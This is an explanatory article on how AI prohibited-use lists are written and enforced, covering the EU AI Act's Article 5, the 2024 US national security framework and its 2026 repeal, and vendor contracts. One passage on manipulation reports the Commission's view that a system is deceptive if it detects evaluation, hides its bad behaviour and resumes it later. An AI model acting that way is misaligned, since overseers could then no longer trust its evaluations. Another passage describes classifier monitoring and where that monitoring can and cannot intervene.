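# How prohibited-use lists for AI are written, interpreted and enforced

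## What a prohibited-use list contains and who can enforce it

A prohibited-use list sets out the uses of artificial intelligence that a law, policy or contract forbids. Legislatures write these lists for whole markets, governments write them for their own agencies, and AI companies write them for their customers. The lists often cover the same subjects, such as surveillance, weapons and manipulation, but they differ much more in their wording and in who can enforce them.

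The main instruments are these:

- The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, took effect on January 25, 2023 and governs weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and the bans in its Article 5 have applied since February 2, 2025; the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) contain the Commission's non-binding reading of them.
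- The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued that October, barred federal agencies from nine uses of AI in national security systems.
- The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June 2026 under the next administration, repealed the 2024 memorandum behind that framework along with its associated guidance.
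- The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of July 8, 2026, added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material.
- AI companies have usage policies, the rules they set for their customers, which *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes as lists of forbidden content and forbidden fields of use.
- The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers add terms of their own, and on January 9, 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the customer use the AI for anything the law allows, into every such contract.

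(The US Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. "The Pentagon" means the same body.)

### The parts of a prohibition

A complete prohibition has six parts. It binds someone, describes an act, and identifies the people or things affected. Usually it also has a qualifier, meaning a word that narrows the ban, and an exception, meaning a use that would fall under the ban but that the text expressly allows. Finally, someone has to decide the doubtful cases. Two real rules, one on reading emotions and one on predicting crime, come apart like this:

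| Part | Emotion rule, White House framework of 2024 | Crime prediction rule, EU AI Act, as the European Commission reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Federal agencies using AI in national security systems | Suppliers and professional users of AI systems in the EU |
| The act | Detecting, measuring or inferring an emotional state | Assessing or predicting the risk that someone will commit a crime |
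| Who is affected | Any individual | Any individual |
| Qualifier | "With the intent or purpose to" | "Solely" on the basis of profiling or personality traits |
| Exception | A "lawful and justified reason", such as the health of consenting government staff | Support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime |
| Who decides | Officials inside the agency | National authorities, and ultimately the EU's Court of Justice |

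Written rules often omit one or more of these parts, and people fill the gaps in practice. If a rule doesn't specify who decides doubtful cases, the person who wants to use the system will probably decide them.

A hypothetical rule might read "no AI for mass surveillance of citizens." It describes an act and a group (citizens, so not foreign residents or visitors), but sets no number for "mass." It also does not specify whom it binds, has no exception and names no one to settle doubts. Under such a rule, a police department could buy the location records of every phone in a city from a data broker, a purchase no statute forbids, and have a model reconstruct everyone's movements to find witnesses to a robbery. On an ordinary reading, the rule covers this use.

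If the ban covers only surveillance done "intentionally," the department can argue that it wanted witnesses and that everyone else's movement histories were a by-product. A strict reader could reply that the department knew whose records it was processing, so the two sides could dispute whether "intentionally" applies to the act or to the goal. Under either reading, the ban no longer covers accidental overreach. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised that kind of case with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company believed that surveillance with Claude could result in "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended."

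If the rule prohibits only "unlawful mass surveillance", the department has not violated it, because the purchase broke no law. The list then forbids only what some other law already forbids, though it may add a penalty, such as the loss of a contract. A serious argument for this wording is that elected legislatures set the boundary, courts have experience applying it, and no private company can overrule either. The argument is weakest where the law has fallen behind the technology. Anthropic objected on this ground, saying that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address." The White House memorandum of 2026 uses slightly broader wording, "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which also covers lawful surveillance that lacked the proper authorization.

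The word "solely" limits a ban in different ways depending on what it modifies. If a list bans surveillance "based solely on AI", the ban stops applying once an analyst looks over the results. If it bans watching people "solely because of their political views", an agency can avoid the ban by producing a second reason, which is seldom hard to find. The White House framework of 2024 had this second weakness. It barred agencies from profiling or tracking people "based solely on their exercise of rights" but didn't say how weighty another reason had to be. The European Commission did set a test for the crime prediction rule. The ban still applies unless any additional element in the assessment is "real, substantial and meaningful".

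### Bans by purpose, technique and effect

The act at the center of a prohibition can be an aim, a method or a result, and each calls for different proof.

The nine American bans of 2024 all depended on purpose, because the list opened with the words "with the intent or purpose to". An investigator would therefore have needed evidence of what the agency was trying to do, such as tasking orders, internal messages, the instructions staff typed into the system, or a choice of targets with no innocent explanation. The system's output alone is rarely enough to prove intent. For example, a list of everyone who attended a rally looks the same whether the agency meant to track the protesters or to warn them of a bomb threat.

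A ban on a technique can be enforced without investigating motives. According to the European Commission's summary, Article 5 of the AI Act forbids building or enlarging a facial recognition database with AI that indiscriminately collects faces from websites or security camera footage. An inspector with access to the collection software, its logs and the database can establish a breach without showing that anyone was harmed. But the rule does not cover an operator who achieves the same result by a different method.

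With a ban by effect, the investigator has to connect the system to something that happened to people, or was likely to. Article 5's ban on harmful manipulation shows how demanding this can be, since it combines all three approaches. The European Commission breaks it into four conditions that must hold together:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
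3. Those techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behavior, so that people take decisions they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distortion, and from the distortion to the harm. Intent to distort behaviour satisfies the third condition but is not required. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes vulnerable users to exercise excessively without rest or water. If some of them can be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, the system is banned even though its provider meant to promote health. A regulator can act before any harm occurs if it shows, from scientific knowledge and what is known of the system's influence on real users, that the effect is likely,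 but this takes much more work than reading a scraper's logs.

### Bans and conditional permissions

Many rules on or near these lists allow a use if somebody approves it or certain safeguards are in place. The 2024 framework had both outright bans and conditional permissions, sometimes for closely related uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to make the final determination of a person's immigration classification. They could use AI that significantly influenced the determination, but this counted as a "high-impact" use and required a risk assessment, realistic testing, trained operators and human oversight.

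A waiver is permission from a named official to depart from a rule in a particular case. Under the White House framework, an agency's Chief AI Officer could waive individual safeguards for up to a year and could renew each waiver, but could not waive any of the nine bans.

Some entries on prohibited-use lists set conditions for a use rather than ban it outright. One of the nine "prohibited" uses was estimating collateral damage and casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained personnel, so an agency that met those conditions could go ahead. Similarly, Article 5 generally forbids police from using live facial recognition in public places but permits it for a few purposes, such as a targeted search for a missing person, with prior authorization from a judge or an independent authority. The European Commission expects most systems that fall within an exception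 to count as "high-risk" and to carry the obligations of that category.

Directive 3000.09 sets requirements that a weapon has to meet, though people often describe it as a ban on "killer robots". When the Pentagon revised it, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

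### Four means of enforcement

National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce Article 5 of the AI Act. They can open a case themselves or act on a complaint, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An authority must first learn that a system exists and then get enough access to see its technique, data or effects. Complaints help only where people notice what happened to them, which is unlikely with subliminal manipulation. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, a large area where the authorities have no jurisdiction.

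Under the American approach of 2024, agencies approved their own uses of AI. Each agency had a Chief AI Officer, a governance board and officials responsible for privacy and civil liberties, who were to review uses, receive reports of misuse and pass them upward. These officials could in principle see more than any outsider, including classified work, but they depended on colleagues to describe a planned use honestly and put it in the right category. The yearly inventory covered only high-impact uses, so a forbidden use that staff had misfiled as routine would not have appeared in it. The White House also stated that the framework created no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government.

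*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* explains that developers make their usage policies binding by writing them into terms of service or licenses. A developer can then suspend a customer, end the contract or sue over a breach, but only if it finds the breach. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called it "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model. The 2026 White House memorandum weakens the contract remedy further by ordering national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts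 with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

**Technical blocking** is the only means of enforcement that can prevent a prohibited use at the moment someone attempts it. The model refuses the request, or a classifier (a second model that scores prompts or outputs for signs of a forbidden use) flags or stops it. Blocking requires access to prompts and answers in real time and the power to interrupt them. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, a monitor records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them and the monitor cannot intervene, so only the model's own refusals can block a request.

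### General-purpose models and dual-use requests

All four means work better on a product with a single purpose. A company that sells a system for recognizing faces in live video has to state that purpose in its manuals and sales material, which a regulator can read. If the purpose is illegal, the regulator can keep the product off the market and block few legitimate uses. A general-purpose model such as Claude drafts letters, writes software and, with access to other tools, carries out long tasks without step-by-step direction. A regulator can learn almost nothing from its documentation about what a particular customer does with it. Taking the model off the market to stop one forbidden use would also stop thousands of permitted ones. And a surveillance project run on such a model may consist of ordinary steps, such as cleaning a data table, matching names and summarizing posts, none of which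 looks like surveillance.

The provider of a general-purpose AI system may have no way of knowing where or why a customer uses a particular function, and the European Commission accepts that this limits what it can ask of providers. For example, a system may be able to infer emotions, which Article 5 forbids in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. In such cases, the Commission expects the provider to exclude the forbidden use in its terms, give proper instructions, and act if it learns of misuse. Monitoring may also be appropriate, depending on how the provider supplies the system, but it must not become general surveillance of customers.

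Sometimes even the full conversation doesn't show whether a request is for a prohibited use. A dual-use request serves a legitimate or a harmful purpose equally well. For example, a request for a program that scans a network for weak points could come from the network's administrator or from someone planning to break into it. (EU officials also use "dual use" in a different sense, for systems sold for both military and civilian purposes.) Researchers who test AI models treat dual-use requests as a separate category. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a study from OpenAI, sorts prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use, where dual-use means that the user's intent is unclear. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is built from sets of three prompts that keep the task roughly the same and change only the apparent intent.

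A ban by purpose is hard to apply when the text of a request doesn't show the purpose. A cautious system will then refuse people it should help. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic resolved the problem by working with the government and its partners to adapt access to the agency's mission and expertise, a solution that depended on knowing who was asking.

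## The US national security list of 2024 and its repeal in 2026

The White House framework of October 24, 2024 told agencies to sort their own uses of AI, avoid nine of them and take precautions with a much larger group. It relied on an advantage that a company selling a model to strangers usually lacks. A government writing a prohibited-use list for its own agencies knows who its users are and can order them to explain what they are doing.

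The framework applied only to AI that formed part of a "national security system", a category in federal law that includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. All other federal uses of AI fell under separate rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run. An agency therefore had to decide which rules applied before it considered the nine bans. Experts who reviewed the policy for the Atlantic Council think tank's DFRLab thought the category was too broad and warned that agencies might apply it inconsistently (*National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The framework also exempted some activities, such as evaluating a product before deciding whether to buy it, so an agency could test an emotion detector without breaching the ban on inferring emotions.

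### Three bans that turn on "solely"

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out in Just Security that an agency could easily get around the first ban, on tracking people solely for exercising their rights, by naming a second reason. Suppose an intelligence unit wanted to follow the organizers of protests at a weapons plant. The ban would apply if the unit's only stated reason was that they had attended three demonstrations, but the unit could avoid it by adding that they lived near the plant, because nothing in the text required the second reason to be suspicious.

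There is still a fair argument for the word "solely." If someone praises a terrorist group online and also buys bomb components, the praise is protected speech, but investigators have good reason to read it. A ban on any reliance on protected speech would stop them. Congress made the same trade-off in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, under which a court may not treat an American as a foreign agent "solely" because of activities the First Amendment protects. But under that law a judge reviews the other evidence and can find it insufficient, whereas under the framework the agency itself decided whether its additional reason was sufficient.

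The ban was also limited to rights under the Constitution and US domestic law. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no constitutional rights, so an agency that used AI to track a foreign dissident abroad because of their speeches could argue that the ban didn't apply.

Another entry barred agencies from inferring a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability status, gender identity or politics "relying solely on biometrics data". This prohibited systems that guessed ethnicity from a face alone, but not systems that also used a surname or travel history. Nor did it cover systems that inferred someone's politics from their posts, because they used no biometrics. The ban seems aimed at the crudest products, which claim to read character or identity from a photograph and which an agency would find easiest to replace.

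The third "solely" ban was in effect a labeling rule. Agencies could not circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI outputs unless a warning made this clear to the reader. Using AI as the only means of producing finished analysis also counted as high-impact, which brought further safeguards. An analyst who added a paragraph from a human source could argue that the report needed no warning, even if a model had written everything else.

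### Two bans that turn on "unlawfully"

Agencies could not use AI to "unlawfully suppress or burden" free speech or the right to a lawyer. They also could not use it to "unlawfully disadvantage" someone because of ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability status or religion.

Both entries permit whatever the law allows, which in national security is a good deal. Immigration law, for example, often treats people differently by nationality, and in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a presidential order that restricted entry from several mostly Muslim countries. An AI system that helped officials apply such an order would disadvantage people by national origin, but lawfully, so the ban would not cover it. The agency's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what was lawful, and their decision would often be final, because people who don't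 know that a classified system has singled them out can't easily sue.

These two bans still made clear to staff that automating an illegal act does not excuse it, and gave civil liberties officials a specific entry to cite. However, the list's opening words, "with the intent or purpose to", narrowed the bans further. The ban on discrimination did not cover a system that unintentionally flagged members of one ethnic group wrongly more often than others. The framework addressed that problem elsewhere by requiring agencies to look for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups in high-impact systems.

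### The remaining four

The ban on inferring emotions had an exception for a "lawful and justified reason", which the drafters didn't define or limit to the health of government staff. A border agency could have called detecting hostile intent a justified reason, and no one outside the agency would have had to agree. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, pointed out this exception in Just Security but still counted the entry as progress because it listed emotion detection among the uses serious enough to avoid.

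The entry on casualty estimates required testing and trained oversight but set no maximum error rate or minimum review time. It covered only the estimate, not the choice of target, so a system that proposed targets and left humans to estimate the casualties was not on the prohibited list, though it might well have counted as high-impact.

The immigration ban applied only to "final" decisions. AI could still recommend a decision, even on refugee or asylum status, and the ban set no minimum for human review. An officer who approved a recommendation every thirty seconds would have complied. The protection against this was in the high-impact safeguards, which required agencies to counter overreliance on AI. An official could waive those safeguards, so the human decision could become a formality without violating the ban.

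The last entry barred agencies from removing a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It was the firmest of the nine, with no exception and no reference to other law. It still allowed AI in early warning and planning, as long as a person stayed involved in the critical steps. On most readings, a human who has only minutes to check an AI system's warning of an incoming attack before passing it on is in the loop. President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping renewed a commitment to the same principle on November 16, 2024, as Liang reported in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024).

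### The high-impact tier

Patel found the rules on high-impact uses more interesting than the bans, and they probably mattered more in daily work. A use was high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, civil liberties, privacy, safety or similar interests. The framework presumed this for AI that controlled or significantly influenced certain activities:

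- tracking or identifying people in real time for military or police action, based solely on biometrics
- classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist or other security threat, where this could affect their liberty, job or immigration status
- determining someone's immigration classification
- handling sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that could be at risk of unintentional weaponization
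- deploying malicious software that could spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure
- producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone
- activities that OMB already treated as sensitive in civilian agencies, such as social media monitoring, where they took place in the United States, affected Americans or concerned immigration.

Each agency reviewed its existing and planned uses against this definition. If a use met it, the agency had to write down the intended purpose, expected benefits and risks, and had to drop the system if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks. Where practicable, a reviewer who had not helped develop the system also had to evaluate it. A separate category covered AI that affected government staff in matters like hiring and promotion, and it carried extra duties such as notice and a route of appeal. Department heads could add to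 any of these lists and had to publish any unclassified additions.

An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a safeguard only after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The last ground is by far the loosest, since any safeguard that slows an urgent project impedes it to some degree. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report each waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days.

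Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, had urged the drafters to have the National Security Council lead reviews of high-impact operations and to set a high bar for waivers. The framework left reviews and waivers to the individual agencies. Brianna Rosen, who had served on the council's staff, objected that an intelligence agency running the waiver process would be "grading its own homework".

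### Oversight from the inside

Agencies reported mostly to other parts of the executive branch and sent their yearly inventories to the national security adviser. The public was to get the total number of waivers each year and as much of the civil liberties officials' annual reports as secrecy allowed.

Deeks pointed out that the memorandum behind the framework did not require any report to Congress. The framework itself did require civil liberties officials to include waivers in the reports they already had to send to congressional committees under a 2007 statute. But Patel warned that such reports had often been "sanitized", and that oversight offices at the Department of Homeland Security had repeatedly failed to stop abuses, including the surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs.

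No outsider could force an agency to comply, because the framework gave no one a right to sue and set up no external board to hear complaints. A person who learned that an agency had tracked them for attending protests could still bring a constitutional claim, but the court would apply the First Amendment, not the list. Congress could ask questions or withhold money, but it could not enforce an executive policy that the president was free to rewrite. Patel noted at the time that a new administration might not keep the policy.

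A commentator in *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that China would not respect American limits and that the United States should be careful not to restrict itself too much.

### Nineteen months in force

The framework gave agencies 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to begin applying the high-impact safeguards. By then President Trump had been in office for three months. In his first week he had ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). The nine bans had no such delay, but for all but their first three months they were overseen by an administration that disliked the policy behind them. Some agency staff may still have applied the rules carefully, since a policy is binding until it is withdrawn.

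Anyone checking whether agencies complied with the list can look for three kinds of document: the annual waiver totals, the departments' lists of added categories and the civil liberties officials' reports. The waiver totals would not cover the nine bans, because no one could waive those. The lists of added categories would show what else a department prohibited, but not whether its staff complied. Only the officials' reports could be expected to include a breach, and the framework let agencies put sensitive material in a classified annex.

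### What NSPM-11 kept and what it dropped

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. Its section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". That guidance probably includes the framework, since the 2024 memorandum ordered it, though section 3(f) doesn't name it. It is less clear whether the rules that agencies wrote to carry out the framework are still in force. Under section 3(e), agency heads must update their policies once new guidance arrives, which suggests that some of the old ones may remain until then.

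The new prohibitions are in section 2(d), one paragraph of a six-page memorandum. It bars national security agencies from developing or using American AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". All use must also respect civil liberties and the laws that protect the privacy of American citizens. The following table compares section 2(d) with the nine bans.

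| Barred in 2024 | Under NSPM-11 | Other law and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking people solely for exercising their rights | Barred if the surveillance is unauthorized or unlawful | First Amendment; the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts records of Americans' protected speech |
| Unlawfully burdening speech or access to a lawyer | Censorship barred; lawyers not mentioned | First and Sixth Amendments |
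| Unlawfully disadvantaging people by race, sex, religion and similar traits | No specific ban | Constitutional equal protection and civil rights statutes |
| Inferring emotions | Dropped | No general federal ban |
| Inferring identity traits solely from biometrics | Dropped | No general federal ban on the inference, though discrimination law limits what officials do with it |
| Casualty estimates without testing and trained oversight | Only a general duty to test AI systems | The laws of war forbid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm |
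| Final immigration decisions | Dropped | Statutes reserve some decisions for officials, such as removal hearings for immigration judges |
| AI-only intelligence reports without a warning | Dropped | Intelligence community standards require analysts to describe their sources and methods |
| Removing humans from critical nuclear steps | Dropped, though the memorandum stresses the chain of command | A 2024 defense act states a policy of keeping human action in nuclear decisions |

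Repealing the two bans that used the word "unlawfully" changed the least, because they had added little to existing law. The repeal had the largest effect where the framework had gone further than other laws, most clearly on inferring emotions and inferring identity from biometrics. An agency that wants to screen travelers' faces for signs of stress no longer needs a "justified" reason, as long as it breaks no other law, and few laws deal with the practice directly.

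Section 2(d) is broader than the old list in some ways. It covers developing AI as well as using it, and it applies to the agencies themselves, whether or not the AI is part of a national security system. Its ban on surveillance isn't limited by the word "solely". "Ideological bias" is new, and so is "censor", which isn't qualified by "unlawfully". The memorandum defines eleven terms, including "robustness" and "steerability", but not censorship, ideological bias or surveillance. It also doesn't specify who can authorize surveillance. If an agency head's signature is enough, the ban on "unauthorized" surveillance restricts few people other than junior staff.

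The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the surveillance ban more narrowly than the memorandum does. It refers to "unlawful surveillance against the American people", which leaves out the word "unauthorized" and everyone who isn't American. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens" although constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens. That criticism is fair for the sentence on privacy, but the surveillance ban just before it isn't limited to citizens.

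Neither list came with much enforcement. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance and repeats that no one can enforce the document in court. It has no inventory of high-impact uses and no published count of waivers. It also orders a revision of the Pentagon's weapons directive and gives agencies more control over AI vendors.

### The arguments over the repeal

The administration argues that earlier policy "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" while competitors moved ahead with little regard for oversight or civil liberties. It also blames the 2024 memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for dependence on single vendors. It believes accountability should run through the chain of command, from voters to the president to the people who carry out a mission.

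The complaint about bureaucracy is plausible for the high-impact tier, which required assessments, evaluations, inventories and waivers for each system. It is much weaker for the nine bans, because an agency with no plans to infer emotions or automate asylum decisions needed no paperwork to comply with them. The White House gave no example of a mission that a ban had delayed, and it could have removed the paperwork and kept the list. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued the opposite when he presented the 2024 policy. He said that "uncertainty breeds caution", so clear rules would let agencies move faster.

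EPIC sees the lack of detail as the main loss. The 2024 framework set out concrete steps for protecting rights, while NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect them but gives little detail on how. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

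Observers disagree about how large the change is. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a decisive shift from governance first to speed first, whereas Klare sees a more cautious turn and cites the surveillance ban as evidence. They use different baselines. Klare compares the memorandum with the administration's hands-off statements of 2025. Even a short list of bans is a step toward restraint compared with those statements, but it is a retreat from the 2024 framework.

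Two people with long experience of military AI played down the difference. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said he did not see "a dramatic break", though he warned that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen". Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, also saw more continuity than change. Both were talking about military AI policy as a whole, where testing and human responsibility carry over. Their view is harder to apply to the prohibited-use list, most of which has no counterpart in the new text.

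The deeper disagreement is about who decides what counts as lawful. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer. Nguyen argues that the memorandum prohibits unlawful domestic surveillance without settling whether AI companies, the executive branch, the courts or Congress may set the limits. He wants Congress to put the ban into law. Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to apply a responsible AI policy, whatever its wording. A statute would help with both problems, since a later president could not repeal it with a memorandum, and Congress could give victims of violations the right to sue.

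### The missing replacement

Section 3(c) of NSPM-11 gave the director of OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to produce a new policy for governing AI in national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out the structure of the committee, which is an interagency body. As of early December 2026, the director and the committee do not appear to have published the policy. They may have missed the deadline or issued a policy that only agencies can read. A classified annex to NSPM-11 was due on the same day.

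Under the memorandum, the new policy should match M-25-21, OMB's rules for civilian agencies, "to the extent appropriate". Those rules have a high-impact tier with safeguards and waivers but no list of prohibited uses. If the drafters follow that model, the new policy could restore much of the 2024 paperwork without the bans.

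## What the EU AI Act bans and how the Commission reads the bans

A president can repeal an American list of prohibited uses with a memorandum. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is part of a statute, binds companies and public bodies across the European Union, and changes only when the EU's legislature amends it. It originally contained eight prohibitions, and a 2026 amendment added others on sexual imagery. The original eight cover AI systems that:

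- (a) use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm
- (b) distort behavior in a similarly harmful way by exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation
- (c) score people over time on their social behavior or personal characteristics, where the score leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment
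- (d) predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits
- (e) build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security camera footage
- (f) infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons
- (g) use people's biometric data to sort them individually by race, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life
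- (h) identify people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with three exceptions.

Points (a) to (g) apply to selling a system as well as using it. Point (h) applies only to use.

On February 4, 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, the European Commission published about 135 pages of guidelines on them. Translations into all official EU languages were available by July 29, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission draws on the Court's judgments about credit scoring, airline passenger data and national security, but those judgments concern other laws and were issued before the bans took effect.

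### Manipulation that causes significant harm

This ban applies only if someone supplies or uses the system, the system deploys one of the listed techniques, and the technique materially distorts behavior. The ban also requires significant harm, and this fourth condition probably excludes the most systems.

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, such as by flashing images too quickly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a scam chatbot imitates a relative's voice. Purposefully manipulative techniques exploit biases or personal weaknesses, and may work even on someone who is aware of the technique.

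The Commission reads the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques as one that can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. A system can learn to manipulate from its training data, or because people rated manipulative answers more highly during training. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took appropriate precautions. The Commission is similarly lenient about chatbots that make factual errors, provided that users know the limits and the system isn't meant for sensitive areas such as health or elections. But it treats a system as deceptive if it detects when it is being evaluated, suspends its bad behavior and resumes it afterwards. Such a system may be illegal if significant harm is reasonably likely.

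The test for distorted behavior comes from EU consumer law. An authority asks whether the technique would appreciably impair the ability of an average member of the targeted group to make an informed decision. If a system tailors its manipulation to each person, the authority can assess the effect on a specific individual instead.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. How significant it is depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small effects accumulate. Bruises or temporary discomfort are normally not enough. The ban does not cover an AI companion that uses human-like emotional cues to keep people engaged, but it can apply if those cues make users dependent in ways that could lead to suicidal behavior. The same app could keep some users engaged and make others dependent in this way. The Commission concedes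 that psychological harm is hard to measure and may take time to appear.

Some systems use a listed technique and remain legal because they do little harm. The Commission's examples are a chatbot that uses subliminal methods to help smokers quit and a training program that sends employees fake phishing messages. The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people free to refuse. A language app can use subliminal cues if users know about them and freely consent.

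In the Commission's view, a shop manipulates its customers if it secretly reads their moods and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The shop would still not violate point (a) if each customer lost only a few euros and suffered no other serious harm. EU consumer law does not require significant harm, so it would probably be the better tool against such a shop.

### Social scoring

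Point (c) bans social scoring by governments and private companies, including systems much narrower than one that rates all of a country's citizens. For the ban to apply, an AI system must evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behavior or their known, inferred or predicted characteristics. The resulting score must lead, or be capable of leading, to worse treatment. That treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behavior.

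The Commission illustrates the boundary with many examples, including these:

| Field | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | A life insurer sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank | A car insurer raises a premium in proportion to dangerous driving recorded by a device in the car |
| Credit | An agency uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide on a housing loan | A lender uses income, expenses and debts, as consumer law allows |
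| Public benefits | An agency predicts fraud from a spouse's nationality or behavior on social media | An agency checks for fraud using relevant data that it collected lawfully |
| Rewards and penalties | A city withdraws benefits from residents partly for returning library books late | An online shop gives faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods |

The ban on social scoring can cover a system even when a human reviews its output, as long as the AI's score played "a sufficiently important role" in the decision. It also doesn't matter whether the organization that produced the score is the one that acted on it. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, on a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a score can count as an automated decision under data protection law even when another company makes the final choice. The Commission applies the same logic to social scoring.

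Most of the entries in the table depend on whether the data is relevant to the decision. If a law specifies which data an agency or company may use for a particular purpose and keeps the consequences proportionate, a system that follows it will usually be outside the ban. The word "unlawfully" in the American list of 2024 also made a ban depend on other law. But in the EU, national law must itself comply with EU law, so a government can't legalize a scoring scheme simply by passing a statute.

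Relevance can be hard to judge, as two examples about refugee camps show. The Commission says the ban may apply if an asylum authority uses cameras and motion sensors to assess over time which migrants might abscond. Yet it allows authorities to use data on people's compliance in a camp for decisions about resettlement or employment, because it considers the data relevant and says migration law protects the people concerned. The Commission doesn't explain why someone's behavior in a camp is relevant to whether they should get a job.

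If an authority investigates, the provider and the user of the system have to show that their data and its consequences are legitimate. The ban is therefore easier to enforce than it seems from its conditions, because the authority doesn't have to reconstruct an opaque scoring system by itself.

### Predicting crime "solely" from a profile

Point (d) applies when an AI system relies solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to assess the risk that a particular person will commit a criminal offence. These characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts and type of car. The stated reason for the ban is that people should be judged on what they have done.

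A police system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status clearly violates the ban. A system that marks children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high risk score most likely does too. Under the Commission's strict reading of "solely", police can't avoid the ban by adding a trivial fact. But AI can help assess the evidence if officers already suspect two people of planning a robbery because they discussed buying guns in a dark web chat group.

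Several kinds of prediction are outside the ban altogether:

- Predictions about places are allowed, such as where burglaries are likely. If the system uses the risk score of a neighborhood to profile someone who lives there, it is making a prediction about a person and the ban can apply.
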